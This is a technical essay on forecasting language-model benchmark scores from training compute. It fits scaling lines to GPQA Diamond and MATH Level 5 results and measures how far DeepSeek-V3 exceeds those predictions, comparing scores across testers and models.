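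*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, ByteDance, 2025) tested a similar idea at a larger scale. The researchers trained small versions of a model and used them to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter version on eight benchmarks. A direct fit from compute to accuracy had an average error of 3.1 points and a maximum error of 6.

They then cut the average miss to about 1.6 points by grouping questions of similar difficulty and fitting a curve to each group. Grouping helps because accuracy is an average of probabilities, while a formula derived from loss averages their logarithms. For example, if two questions have losses of 0 and 2, the model's chances of answering correctly are 100% and about 14%. Those chances average 57%, but the average loss of 1 converts to only 37%. This gap is smaller when the questions are closer in difficulty.

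An outsider predicting DeepSeek-V3's scores can't expect errors of 2 or 3 points. In each study, a single team trained every model with the same kind of data and the same methods and changed only the scale, whereas the 20 GPQA Diamond models come from eleven developers with different data, architectures and post-training. Krajewski and colleagues also did not test MoE models or the effects of post-training, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than 80 times as much compute as their largest run.

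### Separate lines for each model family

One response to these differences is to give each model family (a developer's set of models in several sizes, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B) a line of its own. Ruan and colleagues write the usual relation as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_f + β_f × log(C),

where p is the score as a fraction and f is the family. The left-hand side turns an S-curve into a straight line, and each family gets its own height α_f and slope β_f.

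The case for fitting a separate line to each model family is strong. In the data Ruan and colleagues collected on 77 pretrained models from 21 families, families differ widely in how well they score for a given amount of compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The 30-billion-parameter model of the first Llama family used 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 58%. Falcon 180B used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and scored no better than Llama 2 70B, which used less than a quarter as much.

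Within a family, by contrast, Ruan and colleagues found that their general capability score, built from several benchmarks, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. When they fitted curves to 47 smaller models and tested the curves on 30 larger ones, compute alone gave much worse predictions than the capability scores did. They attribute this to compute not being comparable across families.

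The reference dataset shows a hint of the same thing. For each tenfold increase in compute, the GPQA Diamond score rises by about 8 points from Llama 3 8B to 70B, 9 points from Llama 3.1 70B to 405B, and 4 points from Gemma 2 9B to 27B. All three slopes are below Epoch AI's 12 points for all models together. Slopes from two noisy scores are weak evidence, but the lower values would make sense if the models with the most compute also tended to be newer and better made. A line through all the models would then attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

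A line fitted to DeepSeek's own earlier models is no use for predicting DeepSeek-V3's scores. The earlier models with GPQA Diamond scores are the 67-billion-parameter model (21%), V2 (42%) and Coder-V2 (43%), and their compute ranges only from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A line from the 67-billion-parameter model to Coder-V2 would rise by about 100 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is absurd. Such family lines help when a developer changes only the size of its models, but DeepSeek also switched from a dense model to an MoE model between these two. In addition, the 67-billion-parameter model may have lost points on answer format, and the V2 scores may belong to V2.5.

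### The capability boundary

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. Its capability boundary is the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. The boundary estimates what a good developer could achieve with that much compute, whereas the other curves estimate typical scores.

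They use an S-curve whose floor and ceiling the data can determine, and fit it with a quantile loss. Least squares penalises a miss equally in both directions. The quantile loss for a residual r is

0.98 × r if the model lies above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it lies below.

A model ten points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total, and a model ten points below it adds only 0.2. The fit therefore moves up until only about one model in fifty is still above it. (Zhang and colleagues smooth the corner at r = 0 so that a computer can minimise the total more easily.)

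Zhang and colleagues did not draw their curve through the best score at each level of compute. The best score tends to rise just because more people try, and a single odd model can set it. One model in their data, built on Llama 3.2 1B and with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate why, but they mention that things like overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions cause such spikes.

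To test the method, they divided thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked how many models from the next period stayed below it. On GPQA and three other benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the S-curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The improvement is real but not huge, and much of the boundary's stability evidently doesn't depend on compute.

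MATH Level 5 was the main exception. More new models than expected scored above the old boundary, especially when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models up to June 2024 and tested it on the following three months. They also tested about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released up to March 2026. The boundary still held on most benchmarks, but on MATH Level 5 it had moved up, mainly at high compute. Post-training also raised scores far more on MATH Level 5 than on GPQA, and pretraining compute doesn't include post-training. A curve fitted to MATH Level 5 scores from early 2024 was therefore probably out of date by the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared.

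The published boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5, but it breaks the cut-off rule because it was fitted to all periods together, including 2025. It also describes the best of many attempts, since the data for the first period alone include 167 models built on Llama 3 8B, whereas the reference dataset has one score for it. A 98% boundary fitted to the reference dataset would mostly trace its few highest scores, because 2% of 20 models is less than half a model. A straight line, or an S-curve with its floor fixed at the guessing score, has only two fitted parameters, which is about as many as 20 models can support and barely possible with 12.

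## Working out the predicted scores

A straight line fitted to the reference models predicts that DeepSeek-V3, with an active count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would score about 34% on GPQA Diamond and 29% on MATH Level 5. The prediction error is 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 15 points on MATH Level 5. These figures are new calculations from Epoch AI's public table, not results from a published fit, and anyone can repeat them in a spreadsheet.

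### The GPQA Diamond line

Let x = log₁₀(C / 10²⁴), so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has x = 0 and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has x = 1. The 20 reference models have an average x of 0.463 and an average score of 33.15%.

Least squares then needs two sums. For each model, multiply its distance from the average x by its distance from the average score, and add up the 20 products, which gives 73.6. Then square each model's distance from the average x and add those up, which gives 6.79. The slope is one sum divided by the other:

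b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 73.6 / 6.79 = 10.8 points per tenfold increase.

A least-squares line always passes through the average point, so its height at 10²⁴ FLOP is 33.15 − 10.8 × 0.463 = 28.1. The line is therefore

score = 28.1 + 10.8 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴).

DeepSeek-V3 has x = 0.519, and the predicted score is 28.1 + 10.8 × 0.519 = 33.7%.

Two models account for about half of that slope. Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest model in the set, has an x 1.12 above the average and a score 17.85 points above the average, so it adds 19.9 to the first sum. Yi-1.5-34B, which probably failed on answer format, has an x 0.60 below the average and a score 27.15 points below the average, so it adds 16.3. The slope is therefore uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 18 points.

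The squared residuals add up to 1,274, so the scatter is √(1,274 / 18) = 8.4 points, and the prediction error is

8.4 × √(1 + 1/20 + 0.055² / 6.79) = 8.6 points.

The last term is nearly zero because DeepSeek-V3's x is only 0.055 from the average. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 95% of new models with this much compute should score between 16% and 52%. That range is wide enough to contain 19 of the 20 reference scores.

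The bell curve is a doubtful assumption here because Yi-1.5-34B lies 21 points below the line, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lie about 14 points above it, and these three models account for nearly two-thirds of the squared residuals. The typical miss can be estimated without this assumption by removing one model, refitting the line to the other 19, predicting the missing score, and repeating for every model. The resulting typical (root-mean-square) miss is 8.9 points, close to the 8.6 from the formula. For Qwen2 72B, the model nearest to DeepSeek-V3 in compute, the refitted line predicts 33%, and the measured score is 38%. For Llama 3.1 405B, it predicts 43.5%, and the measured score is 51%.

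Guessing the average score for every new model, without using compute, would give a prediction error of 10.7 points, and using compute reduces that error by only about two points. The line's prediction for DeepSeek-V3 is also close to the result of a simpler method that fits no curve, which is to average the scores of the three models nearest to it in compute. Those models are Qwen2 72B, DBRX and Gemma 2 27B, and their average is 34%.

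### The MATH Level 5 line

The same steps for the 12 MATH Level 5 models give

score = 23.9 + 10.5 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴),

which predicts 29.3% for DeepSeek-V3, with a prediction error of 15.1 points. The 95% range runs from −4% to 63%. A negative score is impossible, so the lower end only means that the line rules out very little.

Compute barely helps predict scores on this benchmark. Guessing the average score would give a prediction error of 15.8 points, less than one point more than the fitted line's error. The standard error of the slope is 7.4 points, so the data are compatible with compute having no effect. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves to Epoch AI's data and found a clear gain from compute on GPQA Diamond but none on MATH Level 5.

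The nearest-neighbour check also gives a different score from the line here. The three models closest in compute, Qwen2 72B, Gemma 2 27B and DeepSeek-V2.5, average 37%, which is about eight points above the prediction but still only half a prediction error. The two models furthest above the line, Qwen2.5 72B (25 points) and DeepSeek-V2.5 (19 points), are the newest in the set, both from September 2024.

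A forecaster who knew more than the training compute could probably have made better predictions. Ruan and colleagues found that results on other benchmarks predicted the GPQA and MATH scores of larger models better than compute did, but that method needs some test results for the new model.

### Changing the choices

The table shows the results of repeating the calculation with different exclusions and with an S-curve in place of the line. "Guessed compute" refers to GLM-4, GPT-4 and Mistral Large on GPQA Diamond, and to GPT-4 and Mistral Large on MATH Level 5.

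| Benchmark and choice | Models | Slope (points per tenfold) | Predicted score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| All models | 20 | 10.8 | 33.7% | 8.6 |
| Only models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 | 3.9 | 37.2% | 6.2 |
| Without the three below-chance scores | 17 | 6.0 | 36.2% | 6.0 |
| Without guessed compute | 17 | 13.9 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| At or above 10²⁴ FLOP, without guessed compute | 11 | 7.3 | 38.3% | 5.8 |
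| Without earlier DeepSeek models | 17 | 12.4 | 32.4% | 7.6 |
| S-curve with a 25% floor | 20 | 8.5 at DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5% | 9.0 |
| **MATH Level 5** | | | | |
| All models | 12 | 10.5 | 29.3% | 15.1 |
| Only models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 | 3.0 | 32.9% | 15.8 |
| Without guessed compute | 10 | 17.6 | 32.6% | 13.8 |
| Without DeepSeek-V2.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 27.3% | 14.3 |
| S-curve with a floor of zero | 12 | 9.6 at DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2% | 15.3 |

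On GPQA Diamond, the slope changes by a factor of more than three, but the predicted score stays between 32% and 38%. On MATH Level 5, the slope changes by a factor of nearly six, but the predicted score stays between 27% and 33%. Each range is narrower than a single prediction error.

The reason is easiest to see if the line is written around its average point:

predicted score = ȳ + b × (x − x̄).

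On GPQA Diamond with all 20 models, x − x̄ is 0.055. A slope of 4 would add 0.2 points to the average score, and a slope of 17 would add 0.9.

The prediction changes when the average score changes. The six models below 10²⁴ FLOP average only 22%, so leaving them out raises the average score from 33% to 38%. It also moves the average x above DeepSeek-V3's, which offsets 0.8 points of that increase. Leaving out the below-chance scores raises the average too, and an analyst can argue for doing so because those scores probably don't measure knowledge. This exclusion affects the verdict on DeepSeek-V3 in a second way, because it cuts the prediction error from 8.6 to 6.0 points and so makes any given miss look more surprising.

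Leaving out the earlier DeepSeek models lowers the prediction by 1.3 points. V2 and Coder-V2 scored well above the fitted line, so a fit that includes them already partly reflects DeepSeek's record. The effect is small because the fit also includes DeepSeek LLM 67B, which scored 21%.

The S-curve gives nearly the same score as the line at DeepSeek-V3's compute. The fitted version is

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^−(−2.86 + 1.26x)),

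with the score in percent. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives about 32.5%, which implies real ability on only 20 of the 198 questions. The curve is much flatter here than at the top of the data. A tenfold increase in compute is worth about 5 points at 10²⁴ FLOP, 8.5 at DeepSeek-V3's compute and 20 at Llama 3.1 405B's. It fits slightly worse than the straight line, mainly because it can't follow the scores below 25%.

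The prediction would have been more sensitive to the slope for a model at the edge of the data. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the straight lines in the table give GPQA Diamond scores from 43% to 56%, a spread of 13 points, compared with 6 points at DeepSeek-V3's compute. So DeepSeek-V3 is an unusually easy case for this kind of fit, at least with respect to the slope.

### Why Epoch AI's slopes are steeper

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, estimated the slopes that Epoch AI published, which are 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. The 12-point slope applies to models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 14 reference models in that range give a slope of only 3.9, well below 12 even allowing for its standard error of 3.3. The slope for all 20 models is 10.8, which is closer to 12 partly because it includes the low scores below 10²⁴ FLOP that Denain's estimate excludes.

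Some of the difference must come from the choice of models. Denain's text mentions DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, none of which is among the reference models. But it mentions them because they beat older models with the same compute, and such models don't necessarily make the line steeper. R1, for example, used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting V3's pretraining and Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of reinforcement learning. That is below the 14 models' average of 5.5 × 10²⁴, and a high score at below-average compute makes the line flatter. A slope of 12 would need newer models with high scores and a lot of compute. These seem the most likely explanation, though the text doesn't list them.

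The slopes also depend on the guessed compute figures. Without them, the slope on MATH Level 5 rises from 10.5 to 17.6, almost exactly Denain's value, and the slope on GPQA Diamond above 10²⁴ FLOP rises from 3.9 to 7.3. The match with Denain's value may be a coincidence, since the standard error is several points.

The disagreement barely affects DeepSeek-V3's predicted scores. Drawing lines with Denain's slopes through the average points of the full reference sets changes the GPQA Diamond prediction from 33.7% to 33.8% and the MATH Level 5 prediction from 29.3% to 28.7%.

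### The capability boundary near DeepSeek-V3's compute

Zhang and colleagues' 98% capability boundary is a harder test for DeepSeek-V3 than the fitted line. They also cover MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with ten options per question. MMLU-Pro is not in the reference dataset. The table compares their values at 10²⁴ FLOP with the fitted lines and with the highest score of any model in the leaderboard table from Hugging Face, which hosts the Open LLM Leaderboard.

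| Benchmark | Fitted line at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Highest leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (Diamond for the line) | 28.1% | 42.4% | 47% |
| MATH Level 5 | 23.9% | 53.9% | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | – | 56.3% | 73% |

Zhang and colleagues give numbers only for 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's active count, and show the rest as curves. Under their formula, the boundary can't fall as compute rises, so the GPQA boundary at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at least 42.4%. And since about 2% of models should lie above the boundary, it is unlikely to be much higher than the leaderboard's best score of 47%. If it rose as steeply as the fitted line, it would reach 48%, so it is probably flatter. The same reasoning leaves a much wider range on the other two benchmarks, from 54% to about 71% on MATH Level 5 and from 56% to about 73% on MMLU-Pro.

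The reference models give a rough second estimate of the upper limit, the score that 98% of new models should stay below. For GPQA Diamond, with 20 models, this limit is about 2.2 prediction errors above the line. At DeepSeek-V3's compute that is 33.7 + 2.2 × 8.6, or about 53%. For MATH Level 5, with 12 models, the multiplier is 2.4 and the limit is about 65%. At 10²⁴ FLOP the same method gives 47.5% and 61%, which is 5 and 7 points above the published boundaries. The two approaches roughly agree, and the reference models give higher limits partly because a limit based on so few models has to include a lot of uncertainty.

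#### What went into the boundary

The published values are based partly on models from January to March 2025, the last of Zhang and colleagues' four periods. A forecaster in December 2024 couldn't have used those models. This probably makes little difference on GPQA, but the MATH Level 5 boundary kept rising, so 53.9% is likely too high for a forecast made in 2024.

Data are also thin near DeepSeek-V3's compute. Zhang and colleagues list every base model (the pretrained model that others build on) with at least ten derived models in a period. Llama 3 8B, at 0.72 × 10²⁴ FLOP, has 633 derived models in total. Only three base models are close to DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP: Gemma 2 27B with 14 derived models, Qwen2 72B with 26, and Qwen2.5 32B with 28. Including Qwen2.5 32B assumes that its developer trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version. Two percent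 of those 68 derived models is about one model, so the boundary at this level depends heavily on the shape of the S-curve and on the many models trained with less compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that their largest errors from one period to the next came in a few groups of models with medium to high compute.

Their paper gives no rule for counting the compute of an MoE model. The choice makes little difference for their data, because all 26 base models are dense, so their active and total parameter counts are the same. The largest model in the leaderboard table has 141 billion parameters, about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's total. An analyst has to choose a count for DeepSeek-V3, and using the active count means applying the curve to a type of model that had almost no influence on it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimate would be too low if some underrepresented family of models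 consistently scored higher for the same compute, and that a new architecture could move the boundary up.

#### A different test

The leaderboard's scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's, even on the same questions. According to Hugging Face's task list, the leaderboard runs GPQA without worked examples and scores the model by the probability it gives each of the four options, adjusted for the option's length. The model writes out its reasoning only in Epoch AI's test, so a model that benefits from reasoning will probably score higher there. The leaderboard also uses GPQA, while Epoch AI uses only the Diamond subset of those questions.

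On MATH Level 5, the leaderboard shows each model four worked examples and accepts only an exact match with the correct answer. Epoch AI shows no examples and asks for a step-by-step solution with the answer on the last line. MMLU-Pro uses five worked examples.

The leaderboard's GPQA scores are not directly comparable with the raw scores that Zhang and colleagues use. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard rescales its main scores so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns the top GPQA score of 47% into 29.4%. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues' 42.4% would be about 23%. MATH Level 5 scores stay the same because the questions have no options to guess from.

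## Comparing the prediction with the measured scores

In Epoch AI's tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% on GPQA Diamond and 65% on MATH Level 5. The fitted lines predicted 34% and 29%, so the model beat its predictions by about 23 and 36 points. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 34% as the score of skilled non-experts with web access and 65% as that of PhD-level experts. The predicted GPQA Diamond score therefore matches the non-experts' score, while the measured score is roughly three-quarters of the way from that to the experts'.

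### The scores by source

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives DeepSeek's own results. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, ran several of the same benchmarks within days of the release, and The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025) lists the results. Vals AI, another testing company, provides a third score for general competition mathematics in its *MATH 500* ranking.

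| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 57% | 56% | – |
| MATH Level 5 | – | 65% | – | – |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | – | 85% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | – | 87% | – |

Epoch AI's 57% on GPQA Diamond almost certainly belongs to the original DeepSeek-V3, because Artificial Analysis got 56% in December 2024, before DeepSeek released an improved version in March 2025. The two versions could have been confused, as probably happened when DeepSeek-V2 was given a score belonging to V2.5. The March version of V3 scored 88.6% on Vals AI's test, eight points more than the original.

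The three GPQA Diamond scores agree to within about three points, which is normal. Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond results with the scores developers announced for eight leading models, and the largest difference was 2.8 points. The developer's score was higher for six models, but chance could explain each of those differences. DeepSeek's score for V3 is 2.1 points above Epoch AI's, which fits that pattern. The mathematics scores vary much more.

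### Why the tester has to match

The prediction comes from scores that Epoch AI measured. If another tester's settings add a few points to every model's score, subtracting the prediction from that tester's result would count those points as part of DeepSeek-V3's lead.

DeepSeek tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's service and got 65.0% on GPQA Diamond. That matches Anthropic's own figure but is ten points higher than Epoch AI's. Claude scored six points above DeepSeek-V3 in DeepSeek's tests and two points below it in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes such differences to settings like the prompt and the temperature, which testers often don't report in full.

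Scores from the same organisation can also change over time. The reference models' scores come from an older Epoch AI table, and DeepSeek-V3's come from Epoch AI's current page for the model. Five models appear in both the table and the current pages, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose MATH Level 5 score is 45% in the table and 50% in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. All five score higher on MATH Level 5 on the current pages, by one to six points and about four on average. On GPQA Diamond, some scores rose and others fell, and the changes nearly cancel out. Epoch AI has reworked its testing software, which is the most likely explanation.

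The GPQA Diamond residual therefore needs no correction. The MATH Level 5 residual is probably about four points too high, so it should be nearer 32 than 36. That is still a very large miss, but the correction matters when the residual is divided by the prediction error.

### MATH-500 and MATH Level 5

DeepSeek reports 90.2% on MATH-500 and no score for MATH Level 5. Subtracting the 29% Level 5 prediction from 90.2% would give a residual of 61 points, which would be too large, mostly because MATH-500 includes easier questions.

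MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who call it a representative subset of the MATH test set. It therefore covers all five difficulty levels. Level 5 makes up 1,324 of the 5,000 test problems, or 26.5%, so a representative sample of 500 has about 132 of them. If DeepSeek-V3 solves a fraction h of the Level 5 problems and a fraction e of the easier ones, its MATH-500 score should be about

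0.265 × h + 0.735 × e.

If DeepSeek-V3 solved 65% of the Level 5 problems, as Epoch AI measured, it would have to solve 99% of the easier problems to reach the 90.2% overall score that DeepSeek reported. To reach Artificial Analysis's 85%, it would have to solve 92% of them, which is more plausible. DeepSeek-V3 probably did better on the Level 5 problems in DeepSeek's tests than in Epoch AI's. If it solved 95% of the easier problems in DeepSeek's tests, it would have needed to solve 77% of the Level 5 problems to score 90.2%.

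Some of that difference may come from how testers grade answers. Epoch AI has a language model judge whether an answer is equivalent to the correct one, so 2.5 counts when the answer key has 5/2. But an answer gets no points if it isn't on a last line in the required form. DeepSeek lists its MATH-500 results as exact matches and had the model pick its most likely next token at every step. Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems, which may differ from the 500 in MATH-500.

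DeepSeek-V3's lead over other models also depends on who ran the test. It beat Llama 3.1 405B by 16.4 points on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests, by 15 on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's and by 9 in Vals AI's. Llama's score was 2.4 points lower in Vals AI's tests than in DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek-V3's was 9.8 points lower. A developer has ample opportunity to find the settings that suit its own model, so the smaller lead deserves some weight.

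### How surprising the miss is

Dividing each residual by its prediction error gives

(57 − 33.7) / 8.6 = 2.7 prediction errors on GPQA Diamond, and

(65 − 29.3) / 15.1 = 2.4 prediction errors on MATH Level 5.

With the four-point correction, the second figure falls to about 2.1. So the mathematics miss is larger in points but less surprising, because compute predicts mathematics scores so poorly that large misses are common.

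If the scatter follows a bell curve, and allowing for the small number of models in each fit, a miss at least this large in either direction would happen about one time in 70 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH Level 5 the odds are one in 25, or one in 16 after the correction. These odds can't be multiplied, because a model that does unusually well on one test tends to do unusually well on the other too.

Both residuals also exceed the largest ones among the reference models, which were 21 points on GPQA Diamond and 25 points on MATH Level 5.

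Changing how the curve is fitted doesn't change the residuals much. Across the exclusions and the S-curve tried earlier, the GPQA Diamond residual ranges from 19 to 25 points, or 2.5 to 3.5 prediction errors. Leaving out the three below-chance scores cuts the residual to 21 points but raises it to 3.5 when measured in prediction errors. Before the correction, the MATH Level 5 residual ranges from 32 to 38 points, or 2.0 to 2.6 prediction errors.

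The odds of one in 70 apply to a model picked at random, but people study DeepSeek-V3 because it did so well for its compute. If 20 new models all followed the old trend, the chance that at least one would miss its predicted score by this much is about 25%, and an analyst who wrote about only that model would calculate the same one-in-70 odds. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with particular models under the same conditions gives better evidence that its scores reflect more than chance.

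### The miss as a multiple of compute

Another way to express the gap is to ask how much compute the line would require for a score of 57%. This means solving the equation of the line for compute:

57 = 28.13 + 10.84 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴)

log₁₀(C / 10²⁴) = (57 − 28.13) / 10.84 = 2.66

C ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 140 times DeepSeek-V3's active count. The residual gives the same multiple, since 23.3 points at 10.84 points per tenfold increase is 2.15 tenfold increases, and 10^2.15 is about 140.

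The line rises so slowly that an ordinary prediction error converts to a large multiple of compute, so the factor of 140 does not justify saying that DeepSeek is 140 times as efficient as everyone else. One prediction error is 8.6 points. At 10.84 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is 0.79 tenfold increases, or a factor of 6. The same arithmetic would convert the seven-point gap between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B into a fourfold difference in compute, although their compute figures are the same.

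Converting the residual into an equivalent factor of training compute requires dividing it by the slope, which is uncertain. At the top of the slope's 95% confidence interval, about 18 points per tenfold increase in compute, the residual corresponds to a factor of 20. At the bottom, about 4 points, it corresponds to a factor of more than 600,000.

A proper interval takes both problems into account. For each possible level of compute, the line gives a 95% range for the score of a new model, and the interval contains every level of compute whose range includes 57%. The lower end is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where the line predicts 38.6% and the range extends 18.4 points either way, so 57% is just inside. The upper end is about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, where the line predicts 106%, which is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%, but the range is wide enough to reach down to 57%. The interval runs from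 about 3 times to about 5 million times DeepSeek-V3's actual compute.

For MATH Level 5, the same calculation gives about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 2,500 times the active count. Its interval has no upper end because the data are compatible with a slope of zero, in which case no amount of compute would raise the predicted score to 65%.

The form of the curve changes the answer too:

| Way of reading compute from a GPQA Diamond score of 57% | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the active count |
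|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 140 |
| S-curve with a 25% floor | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| Line fitted to predict compute from score | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 6 |

The S-curve gives a lower figure because it steepens as scores rise, but both it and the straight line reach 57% only well beyond the range of the data.

The last row estimates compute from the score, so it uses a line that minimises the errors in log compute rather than the errors in the score, as the ordinary line does. Its slope is 73.6 / 2,072 = 0.036 tenfold increases per point, where 2,072 is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their average. A score of 57% is 23.85 points above the average, so the estimate is 0.85 tenfold increases above the average compute, or 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

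If compute predicted scores perfectly, the two lines would be identical and give the same multiple. The multiples differ by a factor of more than 20 because compute accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the scores. The ordinary line gives the compute at which the trend predicts an average score of 57%. The reversed line estimates the compute of a typical model that scores 57%, and such a model usually has advantages other than compute.

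The implied compute factor also changes a lot when the inputs are rounded. A 20-point gap and Epoch AI's published slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute give a factor of 46. Adding three points to the gap and subtracting one from the slope nearly triples it. The residual in points is much less sensitive to rounding, so the argument should rely on it.

### Comparing models directly

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 directly with other models does not depend on the fitted line. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B are useful comparisons because the same testers evaluated all three models, the two were released within five months of DeepSeek-V3, and their developers published enough information to calculate their training compute.

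| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | 3.3 | 7.8 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's tests | 57% | – | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's tests | 59.1% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| MATH Level 5, Epoch AI's tests | 65% | 58% (older table) | 50% |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek's tests | 90.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| MMLU, DeepSeek's tests | 88.5% | 85.3% | 88.6% |

Llama 3.1 405B used about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so the fitted slope predicts that it would score 11.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond. It scored six points lower in Epoch AI's tests, which means DeepSeek-V3 did about 17 points better relative to Llama than the slope predicts. This gap is smaller than DeepSeek-V3's residual of 23 points because Llama 3.1 405B was itself six points above the line. On MATH Level 5, the slope predicts an 11-point lead for Llama, but DeepSeek-V3 led by 15 points,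 a difference of 26 points from the prediction.

The two testers agree closely on Llama's GPQA Diamond score, at 51% and 51.1%. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek's settings lowered its competitors' scores on that test.

The swing is smaller against Qwen2.5 72B. The Qwen model used about 2.4 times as much compute, so DeepSeek-V3 should have scored four points lower on either test. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored ten points higher on GPQA Diamond, a swing of 14. On MATH Level 5 it scored seven points higher, a swing of 11, though the true swing is probably closer to seven because Qwen's score comes from the older table. Either figure is much smaller than the 36-point residual. Qwen2.5 72B came out only three months before DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that much of the residual on mathematics reflects how old the other reference models were.

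DeepSeek also tested four earlier models with known compute, so a line can be fitted to scores from a single tester. The models are DeepSeek-V2 (35.3% on GPQA Diamond), DeepSeek-V2.5 (41.3%), Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. A least-squares fit to the four predicts 42.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59.1%. The residual is 16.5 points, compared with 23 on Epoch AI's data. Four models are too few to estimate the prediction error reliably, and two of them are DeepSeek's own. Still, the gap is large in this second set of tests too, and it is smaller with newer reference models.

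### Where DeepSeek-V3's lead disappears

DeepSeek's report also compares the base models on about 30 tests in one internal framework. These results separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. The table lists scores, in percent, for the tests with the clearest differences.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
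| AGIEval | Standardised exams | 75.8 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a program's output | 59.9 | 59.9 | 69.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 84.8 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 82.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 82.6 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
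| NaturalQuestions | Recalling facts | 33.2 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-High | Reading comprehension | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| RACE-Middle | Reading comprehension | 68.1 | 74.2 | 67.1 |

On mathematics and code, DeepSeek-V3's base model beat the other two base models by 7 to 13 points, so post-training can't account for its whole lead on mathematics, although it may have widened it. The 19-point lead over Llama on AGIEval is probably due partly to the Chinese exams in that test. Llama did badly on the Chinese tests in DeepSeek's set, scoring 72.5% on C-Eval against DeepSeek-V3's 90.1%. Qwen2.5 72B, also from a Chinese developer, was only four points behind DeepSeek-V3 on AGIEval.

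DeepSeek-V3 has no lead over Llama on common sense and factual recall. DeepSeek counts gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties, which covers HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Llama was slightly ahead on PIQA and NaturalQuestions. Matching a model that used 11.5 times the compute is still a good result for DeepSeek-V3, and some of these tests leave little room for a lead. But a forecaster who measured the gap with these tests would have found it much smaller than on GPQA Diamond.

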